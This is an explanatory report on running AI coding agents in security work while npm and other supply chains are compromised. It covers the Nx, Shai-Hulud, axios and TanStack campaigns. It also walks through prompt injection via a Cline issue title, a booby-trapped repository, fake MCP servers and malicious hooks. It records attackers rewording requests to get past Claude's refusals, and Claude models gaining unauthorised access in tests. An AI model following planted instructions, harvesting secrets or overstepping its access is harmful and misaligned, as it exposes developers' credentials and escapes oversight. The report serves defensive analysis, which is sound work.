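# Deploying Claude-style AI agents in security work when the software supply chain may be compromised

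## AI agents, credentials and the software supply chain

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by running commands and using tools. Companies have begun to give agents security work, such as searching company code for vulnerabilities, fixing them, reviewing changes and investigating attacks. Anthropic's Claude models are among the systems they use. To do this work, an agent needs access to the source code, the ability to run programs and, for some tasks, credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system).

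The agent also depends on software that its operator did not write. Most programs use packages, which are units of reusable code by outside authors, and rely on hosting platforms and tools to store, build and publish the result. These packages, platforms and tools make up the software supply chain. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through code, tools or services they already trust. A company that wants an agent for security work therefore has to ask whether it can safely grant that much access when part of the chain may be compromised.

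### One job, from alert to release

Suppose a company keeps its web application's code on GitHub, and GitHub's Dependabot service raises an alert about a vulnerable JavaScript package that the application uses. An engineer can now assign that alert to Claude or another coding agent. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026), the agent reads the alert, works out how the project uses the package, drafts a fix and tries to repair any tests that the update breaks. Many fixes need only a new version number, but others need an agent or a person because a major upgrade changes functions that the company's code calls.

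The engineer could also give the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running Claude as an agent on a developer's machine, and that version is easier to trace. Claude Code is a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, carries out its actions and enforces permissions. Without a harness, the model can only produce text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the model gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats, sometimes through dozens of actions.

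The agent starts by reading the repository, which holds the project's code and history. It takes in source files, comments, documentation and often an instruction file that developers have written for agents. This carries a risk even before any outside code runs. All of the text reaches the model as a single sequence, and Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that nothing in that sequence enforces a separation between instructions and data. Anyone who can add text to the repository can therefore attempt a prompt injection, which means planting text for the agent to read and treat as instructions. Such text is hard to filter out because software documentation is full of legitimate commands to run.

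The agent can use more or less the same credentials as the engineer. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An engineer who has logged in to the company's cloud account has in effect logged the agent in as well. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for such access, which comes with the environment without anyone granting it for the task.

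Next the agent downloads the repaired version from a package registry, a public store of reusable code. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, which GitHub runs, and the main one for Python is PyPI. Packages depend on other packages, so one update can bring in code from several developers the engineer has never heard of. Until July 2026, a package could also include a script that npm ran automatically during installation. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12 no longer runs these scripts unless someone explicitly allows them. In the same month, GitHub made Dependabot's routine version updates wait until a release is at least three days old, which gives people time to notice a malicious one. Security updates skip the wait, which is sensible because a delay would leave a known vulnerability open. But this means a brand-new release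 gets in fastest through a vulnerability fix, like the one the agent is installing here.

Then the agent runs the tests, and the tests execute the new package. The change in npm 12 therefore delays a stranger's code but does not prevent it from running. Unless it is confined, that code can use the same files, network and environment variables (settings that often contain keys) as the engineer's other programs. The usual remedy is a sandbox, which limits the files, systems and networks a program can reach. Claude Code includes one, but it is off by default. When turned on, it covers the shell commands that the agent runs, but not the agent's file tools or some helper programs. Under its default settings, a sandboxed command can write only to a few folders and has no approved network addresses. It can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files, until someone lists the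 files it must not read.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the main code. This requires a credential with write access to the repository. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes three automatic checks: a scan of the new code for vulnerabilities, a comparison of new dependencies with GitHub's database of security advisories, and a search for credentials left in the text. The comparison can only catch packages that somebody has already reported, so a malicious release from the same morning would probably pass. The remaining check is a human reviewer, and GitHub warns that agents can produce incomplete patches or introduce new problems.

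In many projects, a pull request also starts the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software (CI/CD). Code that had run only on one laptop then runs on a server, which may hold credentials for the company's live systems. Goel describes pipelines as amplifiers of privilege. An agent in a tight sandbox may still be able to trigger a workflow with much wider rights, then read tokens that the workflow wrote to its logs.

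The last stage is release. If the company publishes its own packages, its pipeline can publish to npm, so a bad dependency can spread to the company's customers. Two npm features reduce this risk. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes the first, trusted publishing, in which the pipeline uses a short-lived credential tied to a particular workflow instead of a stored token. This gives an attacker little to steal, but it doesn't stop the pipeline from building and publishing compromised code. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes the second, staged publishing, which holds a finished package in a queue until a maintainer passes a two-factor check and approves it.

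Even if the agent never touched the publishing credential, the package it installed has run on the machine that could use that credential.

How much of an agent's work a person sees depends on the setup. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy. The most important distinction here is whether a supervisor approves individual commands or risky steps, or only the finished outcome, such as a pull request. In the second case, the agent has finished its downloads and test runs before a human looks. Claude Code's default has moved in that direction. New terminal sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, approves or denies most of the agent's proposed actions.

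### Three ways harm can arise

In the simplest case, the agent installs a compromised package. The model makes no identifiable mistake, and an engineer running the same command would have got the same result. Jha and colleagues note that coding agents often install dependencies automatically while working on a solution, so a single upstream compromise can reach many projects with no further effort from the attacker.

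An attacker can also take over the agent through hostile text in a README file or a pull request comment, even if every package is clean. A stolen employee account is another way to control the agent. Goel describes company-wide agents that can fetch code the person asking isn't authorized to see, so a stolen login gives a thief access to more code through the agent than it would alone.

An agent may also do something nobody authorised without any attacker being involved. It might use a more powerful tool than the task requires, or find a way round a deliberate restriction. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both weak containment and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit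 of a narrow task.

Jha and colleagues put manipulated agents and unreliable agents into one class, "compromised agents". It seems better to separate them when choosing controls, because a filter for hostile text can't stop an agent that oversteps when no hostile text is present.

Goel ran a small experiment that touches all of this. The test agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel put it through four scenarios, ten times each without defences and ten times each with a simple defence:

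| Unsafe behaviour | Runs without defence | Defence | Runs with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the shell where file tools would do | 4 of 10 | Shorter list of permitted tools | 0 of 10 |
| Following instructions planted in repository files | 9 of 10 | Filtering the content | 5 of 10 |
| Exposing secrets held in environment variables | 10 of 10 | Removing the secrets | 0 of 10 |
| Leaking secrets through a pipeline script | 10 of 10 | Checking scripts against a policy | 0 of 10 |

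These figures are more useful for comparing defences than for estimating how often current agents misbehave, because the scenarios were artificial, the model is now old, and Goel offers the numbers only as an illustration. Removing the agent's access to secrets and tools worked in every run and only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed, whereas trying to recognise hostile text failed half the time.

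### One model, several configurations

Claude agents can differ in which tasks they will carry out, because Anthropic releases the same underlying model with different safeguards. Its generally available models run with cyber classifiers, which are separate models that read an AI model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking activity, such as writing malware. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 was the same model as the public Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and in August Anthropic still described it as running without cyber safeguards.

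The arrangement has since become more graded. The current pair is Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that they are the same underlying model. They score 74.6% and 75.3% respectively on a test of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of vetted access to Mythos for security work. Defense Access covers work like incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised penetration tests and write exploits. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government. Each tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that vary by tier, and Anthropic warns approved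 users that they may still run into blocks. The claim that Mythos has no classifiers was roughly true in the summer but is now out of date.

Public models also differ in how much security work they block. When Opus 5 came out in July, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 could look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, and blocked requests went to an older model. (The current Opus is 5.5.) Customers without access to Mythos can still get its results through Claude Security, a scanning product that runs the model over their own code and returns findings with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model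 directly.

The dependency fix needs no special access, since Anthropic lists patching known issues among the everyday tasks that its public models will do. The cyber classifiers offer little protection on that job, though. They are meant to stop people from using Claude as a hacking tool, and they do not vet the packages that an agent installs. Other controls, including the separate classifier in auto mode, are meant to keep the agent within its task.

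### What "safe" could mean

If the company now asks whether the job is safe, it could mean whether the job is certain to cause no harm. Neither an agent nor an engineer can meet that standard while running strangers' code with credentials within reach. The answer in that sense is always no, so the question is little help in making a decision.

Deploying an agent safely could mean keeping any harm small and reversible. This is close to Goel's recommendation of a bounded "blast radius", and it depends more on the setup than on the model. A bad draft pull request wastes only a few minutes, because someone closes it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so an engineer can restore the earlier version. Anthropic says these copies do not cover databases, deployments and other remote systems. A company that deploys the agent can cancel a leaked token, but it cannot undo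 what a thief did with the token in the meantime, or remove a release that customers have already installed on their machines.

Or it could mean that the risk is no worse than with a human engineer who has the same access. This is perhaps the most natural standard for an employer and the hardest to apply, because it requires error rates for both. The employer would also have to decide whether to count incidents per task or per year. GitHub lets an engineer assign several agents to the same alert, each working independently, so agents that match a human on every task could still cause more incidents in a year by doing more tasks.

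The same agent can meet one standard and fail the other. An agent that drafts patches in a sealed sandbox with no secrets fails the first standard but easily meets the second. If it had a senior engineer's release credentials, it might be as careful as that engineer, but a single mistake could still reach every customer.

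## Compromised packages and developer tools

Between August 2025 and May 2026, attackers ran four large campaigns that put malware into packages on npm, where the agent in the dependency example got its update. They got in by different routes but always targeted the credentials on developers' machines and build servers, where coding agents also run.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of it and several related packages. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's postmortem for the Nx team, traces the attack to an automated workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. A flaw in the workflow let an outsider run commands with the repository's permissions, which were broader than necessary because the project still had an old GitHub default. The attacker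 used this access to reach the publishing workflow and steal the team's npm token.

The malicious versions of the Nx packages stayed on npm for four hours. Some victims got them without running an install command, because Nx Console, the Nx team's extension for the VS Code editor, had installed them automatically, according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

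The malware collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and environment variables, then posted them in public repositories it created under the victims' GitHub accounts. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets, about half still valid when it checked. Two days after the first attack, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counts over 6,700 of these repositories and GitGuardian counts 10,767. Many of the repositories held more credentials.

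The malware also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran whichever it found with permission prompts switched off and instructed the tool to list files likely to contain secrets. The results became public, so researchers could measure how well this worked. About half of the victims Wiz examined had at least one of these tools, compared with a third in GitGuardian's data. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Other attempts failed for reasons such as an account with no credit left, a Gemini default that confined it to the project folder, or a search that covered only Nx's own files. The AI search produced data in under a quarter of Wiz's cases and in a similar share of GitGuardian's (95 of 366 systems). Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files taken.

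GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, and calls them an "unintentional but valuable security control". That seems generous, because the attacker reworded the request during the attack and Wiz saw the refusals change with the wording. The rest of the malware also collected tokens without a model's help. The models are more than a year old, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current agent would respond.

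npm ended the attack by removing the packages and revoking the team's tokens. Nx then moved to trusted publishing, with a manual two-factor approval for each release. The victims' exposure lasted longer. GitHub deleted the repositories full of leaked secrets, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later, until GitHub revoked most of them around 30 August. When Wiz published its figures, over 40% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid. Wiz also contacted more than 50 large organisations about the leak, and the vast majority had not known that it affected them.

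### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

A stolen npm token is especially useful because it lets the thief publish packages. Shai-Hulud, which the security company Socket disclosed on 15 September 2025, automated the cycle of stealing tokens and publishing with them. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the start of the attack to the package @ctrl/tinycolor. It is less clear how the first account was compromised. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) says only that the compromise "likely began with a credential harvesting campaign".

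*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes malware that searched infected machines for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. The malware sent these credentials to the attacker and uploaded them to a public repository. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to other packages and published new versions. A single install on a maintainer's machine could therefore infect several more packages without further action by the attacker.

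On 23 September, CISA reported more than 500 infected packages and CSA Singapore reported more than 180. Both figures are for packages, so they can't be compared with the 1,700 users in the Nx case. The infected packages included some from CrowdStrike, a large security company.

Each newly infected package was online for a different period, so there was no single moment of removal either. CISA advised companies to return to versions from before 16 September and to replace all developer credentials immediately. GitHub told the CERT Coordination Center in October that it had resolved the incident and added controls. Snyk's *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared* (2026) records a follow-on wave about a month later, in November, that reached more than 600 packages, including releases from Zapier, PostHog and Postman.

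### axios, March 2026

Axios is a library for making web requests, with over 100 million downloads a week. Many projects include it only because another package depends on it.

The lead maintainer described the attack in a postmortem, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. About two weeks beforehand, someone posing as a company founder invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, and then to a meeting on Microsoft Teams. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their system was out of date and installed the missing item, which was remote-access malware. The attacker took the npm credentials from the computer.

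The first malicious release went up at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, and one for an older branch followed about 40 minutes later. Both pulled in a new dependency that installed remote-access malware on macOS, Windows and Linux. Huntress, which monitors customers' computers for attacks, saw the first infection 89 seconds after the release. At least 135 of the machines it monitors contacted the attacker's server. The worldwide total is unknown, but Trend Micro saw related activity in government, finance, healthcare and several other industries.

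What the attacker stole is less clear. The malware sent back lists of folders and running programs, then waited for commands, so it could have taken any file or key on the machine. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) tells victims to replace all credentials that the affected systems may have exposed. Sophos linked traces of the attack to a North Korean state-sponsored group and had seen no follow-on activity when it published.

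Community members noticed the release at around 01:00 and reported it on GitHub, where the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. Another axios collaborator then contacted npm directly, and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared. According to Huntress's timeline, Socket's automated scanner had flagged the new dependency as malware about 16 minutes before the axios release that used it, but the machines that installed axios did not receive that warning.

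One of those machines was at OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated workflow for signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. The workflow had access to the certificate that marks software as coming from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded from the order in which the steps ran that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The company blamed its own configuration, which followed a movable version label and set no minimum age for new packages.

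### Mini Shai-Hulud, April and May 2026

The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign began on 29 April 2026 with four packages from the software company SAP, which together had about 570,000 downloads a week. Snyk's timeline starts at 09:55 UTC, and the first victim's stolen data appeared on GitHub less than six minutes later. SAP says an intruder pushed malicious commits that took over the release workflow. The workflow could publish without anyone's approval. SAP had released clean versions of three packages by 13:46. The fourth still defaulted to the malicious version when Snyk published its account.

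The malware took credentials for GitHub, npm, cloud accounts and password managers. It also took Claude Code's configuration file and the settings for the outside tools that agents connect to. It encrypted everything before uploading it, so victims can't tell which data they lost and have to assume that they lost every credential on the machine.

Removing the package did not remove the malware, which had used the stolen GitHub tokens to add settings files to every repository it could write to. These files restarted the malware through a Claude Code feature that can run a command when a session starts and a VS Code feature that can run one when a developer opens a folder. A colleague who had never installed the package could infect their machine by pulling the latest code and opening Claude Code. Hive Security therefore recommends auditing such files before opening an unfamiliar project. Developers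 had reported both features as security problems about two weeks before the attack. Microsoft had closed the VS Code report as intended behaviour, and Anthropic had not yet answered the Claude Code report.

The malware gave these commits an author name that suggested Claude and a routine message about updating dependencies. Anyone can put any author name on a commit, so the name alone is no evidence that an assistant or its account took part. This makes some of the reporting hard to interpret. Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* (2026) says the attackers used an AI coding assistant's own GitHub access to put malicious code into a corporate repository, and calls this a first. SAP's statement mentions only an unauthorised actor.

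On 11 May the campaign reached TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications, and the attackers published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages. SLSA (2026), the site of a standard for recording how software is built, explains that the attackers planted code in a cache that the release workflow reused, and that this code extracted a short-lived publishing credential from the build server's memory. According to traeai's summary of TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attackers stole no npm tokens. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the compromise from outside researchers, not its own monitoring.

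The malware then spread through other projects' packages. The next day, NewMaxx (2026) collected security companies' counts in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* and reported at least 169 affected packages on npm and PyPI, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. The counts differed between trackers and were still changing. Hive Security lists another 323 packages on 19 May.

The attack compromised two employee devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took a limited set of credentials from internal source code repositories. The repositories also held signing certificates, so the company had to replace certificates for the second time in two months. After the axios compromise, OpenAI had started making its computers wait before accepting new packages, but the two devices did not have that setting yet. At Grafana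 Labs, another victim, the theft led to a ransom incident. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers had reached the company's GitHub environment but no customer production systems.

No single action stopped the campaign. SAP added a manual approval before its release step, while TanStack purged its caches and removed the unsafe workflow patterns. Users had to do their own cleanup and choose the order of steps carefully. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports Socket's advice to replace npm tokens first. However, NewMaxx lists a component that wipes data when the victim revokes a stolen token, so it is probably wise to disconnect the machine before revoking anything.

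### Other cases in 2026

Socket suspects the group TeamPCP of running Mini Shai-Hulud. Datadog Security Labs links the same group to attacks in March on LiteLLM, Trivy, Telnyx and Checkmarx, but considers the axios compromise unrelated.

| Case | When | What the attackers compromised | Why it matters for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | A Python library that programs use to call many different AI models | Machines that run it tend to hold keys for AI services |
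| Trivy | March 2026 | A vulnerability scanner; the attackers used stolen tokens to publish a malicious VS Code extension | The extension targeted five AI coding agents, according to Snyk |
| Bitwarden CLI | Before 29 April 2026 | The command-line version of a password manager; Mend blames the attackers behind the SAP case | Scripts and pipelines use it to fetch secrets |
| Miasma | By June 2026 | Packages, in a campaign that Hive Security puts in the same family as Mini Shai-Hulud | The family leaves itself in the settings of developer tools |

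An agent used to find vulnerabilities would naturally run a scanner over the whole codebase, so a company can't exempt security tools such as Trivy and Checkmarx from its checks just because they are meant for protection.

### Why stolen publishing rights keep being the cause

npm accepts a release from anyone with a valid credential for the package. That person can send code straight to every user without passing the reviews that protect the project's repository. Many projects accept minor updates automatically, so their next install fetches the new code. Strumpflohner calls this the Nx team's "one critical mistake": anyone who got into the repository could also publish to npm.

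The credentials are also exposed, because maintainers and pipelines need them for routine work on machines that regularly install other people's packages. An attacker who infects one maintainer's machine can go on to infect that maintainer's users, some of whom maintain packages of their own.

Two-factor authentication gives limited protection because it protects logins, and a stored token can work without a new login. The axios maintainer had it "on practically everything". VentureBeat wrote that axios had adopted every defence the security community recommended, but Huntress's account contradicts this. The project had set up trusted publishing, a safer method, on its main branch, but its workflow still supplied an old long-lived token as well. npm uses the token when it receives both, so trusted publishing had no effect.

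VentureBeat also observed that all three major npm compromises in the seven months up to the axios compromise had exploited maintainers' credentials. That description fits the later SAP and TanStack cases less well, because the attackers took over the release workflow, which at TanStack created a new credential for them. InfoQ reports criticism that trusted publishing lets a compromised workflow create credentials for every package tied to its repository. As projects retire their stored tokens, attackers will presumably target pipelines more. Nx now requires a person to approve each release, which would interrupt either kind of attack if that person checks what the release contains.

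### What provenance records prove

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a package came from. When a pipeline builds a release, it identifies itself to a signing service, and the resulting signature ties the package to a particular repository, workflow and version of the code. Anyone can check the signature later.

The Nx team recognised the attack because the malicious packages had no provenance record. The missing record didn't protect people installing them, since npm also installs packages without provenance. The malicious axios release lacked a record too. Trend Micro notes that every legitimate release in the 1.x series is published through GitHub, whereas the attacker published directly with a stolen token. A rule that refuses new versions without provenance if earlier versions had it would have blocked both attacks. Nx has since added provenance checks to its own tools.

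All 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages would have passed that rule because they carried valid provenance records naming the correct repository and workflow. SLSA says valid provenance did not protect anyone in this case. The attackers' code ran inside TanStack's real release workflow and signed with that workflow's identity, so every statement in the records was true.

A valid record is good evidence that nobody published the package from somewhere else with a stolen token. It doesn't show that the workflow ran only the code its maintainers intended, or that the package is safe, since a malicious maintainer could produce a valid record for malware.

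Waiting before installing new package releases would have protected an agent better than checking their provenance. npm removed the malicious Nx and axios releases within about four hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided both. OpenAI says its new settings would have prevented the download of the TanStack malware, which had valid provenance. CISA recommends waiting seven days, but that would not help against malicious code that stayed hidden for longer.

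### What changes when an agent does the installing

The investigators of these attacks measured some of what an agent might add to the risk. The rest is inference.

The speed measurements cover automation in general, not agents in particular. Huntress considers the 89-second infection consistent with build pipelines and developers' machines that fetch the newest version automatically. At OpenAI, a scheduled process ran the malicious version of axios without a person or agent deciding to install it. The data contain little about agents. While investigating axios, a Huntress analyst noted that infections were "coming from multiple sources and not just OpenClaw", an AI agent that people run on their own computers. This implies that some infections came through OpenClaw, but Huntress doesn't give a number.

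The effect of more installs is conjecture, because none of these investigations compares infection rates for agents and engineers. For illustration, suppose malware sits in one package for three hours in a year, and each install fetches the newest version at a random time. A single install then has about a 0.03% chance of fetching the malware. The chance of at least one infection is about 3% with 100 installs a year and about 29% with 1,000. An agent that rebuilds a project from scratch for every task could plausibly reach 1,000 installs where an engineer would not. If the project pins its versions, meaning it lists exact ones and accepts no others, the extra installs add almost no risk, since they fetch the same files each time. The exception is a task meant to update a dependency, like the fix in the earlier example.

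The evidence on credentials is firmer. In the Nx case, AI tools helped to find files containing secrets, and most of the valid secrets were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Mini Shai-Hulud targeted Claude Code's configuration directly. A company that connects an agent to its ticket system, cloud account and code host may put the credentials for all three on one machine, when before they might have been spread across several people's computers. How often companies do this is unknown.

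An agent could also be worse than a person at cleaning up after a compromise, or at least no better. The axios malware deleted its installer and replaced the package's description with a harmless one. UNU, the United Nations University, warns that neither running npm's audit command nor inspecting the folder by hand will reveal the compromise afterwards. An agent that inspects its own machine after an alert would find an ordinary-looking package and might well report no problem. It should compare its installation records with the published list of bad versions and treat a match as an infection, even if the folder looks normal.

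Companies often run agents on temporary machines that they delete after each task. This keeps malware from persisting but may not keep it from stealing credentials. On Linux, the axios malware had no mechanism for surviving a restart. Huntress suggests that the attackers expected to infect short-lived build servers, where the valuable target is the secrets available during the build. An agent's temporary machine is exposed to the same theft if the company loads credentials onto it before the package install runs.

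## Hidden instructions in repositories, tools and settings files

An attacker can also steer an agent through prompt injection, without infecting a package or breaking any software. An unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline in February 2026 almost certainly began with a prompt injection in the title of a bug report.

### Why a model confuses reading with orders

Before each step, the harness assembles the context window, which is the text the model will read. For a coding agent, Jha and colleagues say this includes the developer's request, source files, issues, configuration and compiler messages. The harness also adds the output of each command, so an error message can influence what the agent does next. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and planted text that gets into those notes could keep affecting the agent after someone deletes the original file.

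The harness marks which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and developers train models to give tool results less authority. But the markers are only more text in the same sequence, and the model follows them only because it learned to from examples. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent.

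The model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because following a project's setup steps is often part of the job. It has to guess which instructions the engineer would approve of.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that people use as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on each new issue (a bug report or request) in their GitHub repository, to give users a quick first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that the workflow pasted the issue's title straight into Claude's instructions, so no label marked it as outside material.

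According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the workflow could read the code and write to issues but could not change the repository. However, it shared a cache with a second workflow, which published a test version of Cline every night. Anyone who controlled the first workflow could leave files in the cache for the second one to run. The second workflow held tokens for npm and two extension stores, and those tokens could also publish production releases.

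Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, wrote three more times without getting a useful answer, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they held working tokens for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced every publishing credential, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

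At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. StepSecurity estimated that the bad version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in the same article, considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malware and the script did not start its background service. The attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

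The maintainers' documents do not quite settle whether the theft began with planted text. In their advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, the maintainers blame a compromised npm token. The postmortem describes the issue workflow as a route an attacker could take. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February and called the issue workflow the "most obvious path", but was not certain.

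The best evidence is a deleted issue that Bargury recovered from an archive of GitHub activity and described in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published, with a title containing instructions for Claude. The attacker had apparently copied the method from Khan's test repository, which was public at the time. Bargury could not recover the files that the planted text led to, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) still uses the word "reportedly". But the dates fit closely enough that it seems safe to treat the issue as the starting point. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, which would explain the harmless payload.

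Several ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack. An agent that sorts issues only needs to read files and post replies, so Khan recommends taking away its shell and its ability to write files. A hijacked agent could then have posted a strange reply but not tampered with the cache. Khan also advises keeping caches out of release workflows and using separate credentials for test versions. StepSecurity noticed that version 2.3.0 lacked the provenance record that legitimate Cline releases carry, so users could have blocked it with a rule against new versions missing a record that earlier ones had. By default, npm 12, released five months later, would not have run the added script.

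### A repository with nothing to find

Khan's attack left a suspicious sentence that someone could notice. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, showed in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* that an attack can work without one. They asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running, and every file in the project looked ordinary. The agent followed the setup notes, met an error and ran the fix that the error message recommended. The fix started a script that fetched a command from outside the repository and ran it, which gave the researchers control of the machine with all the developer's permissions.

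The repository did not contain the malicious command, so a scan would not have found it, and the agent never saw it either. It is debatable whether the model made a mistake, since the user had asked for a working project and a person following the same notes would probably have done the same. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate and do not name the model, so their work shows the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

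They recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. This would help, though a script can download something different each time. They also recommend treating setup instructions from an unfamiliar repository as untrusted code. In practice, that means first running the project in a sandbox with no credentials and no outbound access.

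### Connected tools and plugins

Agents often reach ticket systems, databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools to a model. An MCP server, the program that provides the tools, sends a description of each one. The harness adds these descriptions to the context window to guide when the model uses each tool. The server's author can therefore write instructions to the model where users rarely look. A description can also mention other tools, so a server that only looks up exchange rates could influence how the agent handles email. Approving a server once guarantees little if its author can change the description later.

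The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes the latest fake servers, two that the security company Apiiro investigated in November. They posed as helpers for cryptocurrency exchanges and used malware instead of hidden instructions. When an agent started one on a Windows computer, the server launched malware that stole data and replaced copied payment addresses with the attackers' own. In Apiiro's test, the malware launched before the agent had called any tool, so an approval prompt for a tool call would have come too late.

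The attackers had also made the projects look popular. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to be fake. About $49,900 reached the attackers' addresses, but Apiiro could not say how much of it came from victims.

Claude Code plugins and skills, add-ons that give the agent new abilities, carry much the same risk because they can include code. On 30 November, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported fake ones that collected passwords and GitHub logins. It advises checking the developer, reviewing the permissions and keeping credentials out of files that plugins can read.

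Perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented either attack, because the user installed the malware. A company could prevent most such cases by allowing only reviewed servers and plugins, at fixed versions. It should also confirm that its sandbox covers them, because a sandbox that confines only the agent's shell commands may leave an MCP server running with the user's full permissions.

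### Settings files that run commands

Claude Code reads some settings from the project folder so that a team can share them. These settings can include hooks, the automatic commands that Mini Shai-Hulud used to restart itself. The harness runs hooks without going through the model, so training the model to resist planted text does not stop a malicious hook.

Between July and October 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported three flaws in how Claude Code handled these files. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how a hook could run as soon as the user accepted a general question about trusting the folder, with no warning that it would execute anything. A project could also approve its own MCP servers, which started before the user had answered that question. The third flaw let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic and capture the user's Anthropic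 key, also before the user had answered. The key could give access to files that a whole team had stored in a shared workspace.

Anthropic had fixed all three by the end of December 2025. Claude Code now gives a clearer warning and does not start MCP servers or make network requests until the user agrees. Much of the protection therefore depends on one click, and in May 2026 Digital Today reported that the security company Adversa AI had found the default answer to the prompt was "trust".

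The warning is also less useful when a bad settings file arrives in a project the developer already trusts. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend reviewing changes to these files as strictly as changes to source code. A team could enforce this by requiring a named reviewer to approve changes to the folders that hold them.

### How often planted text works

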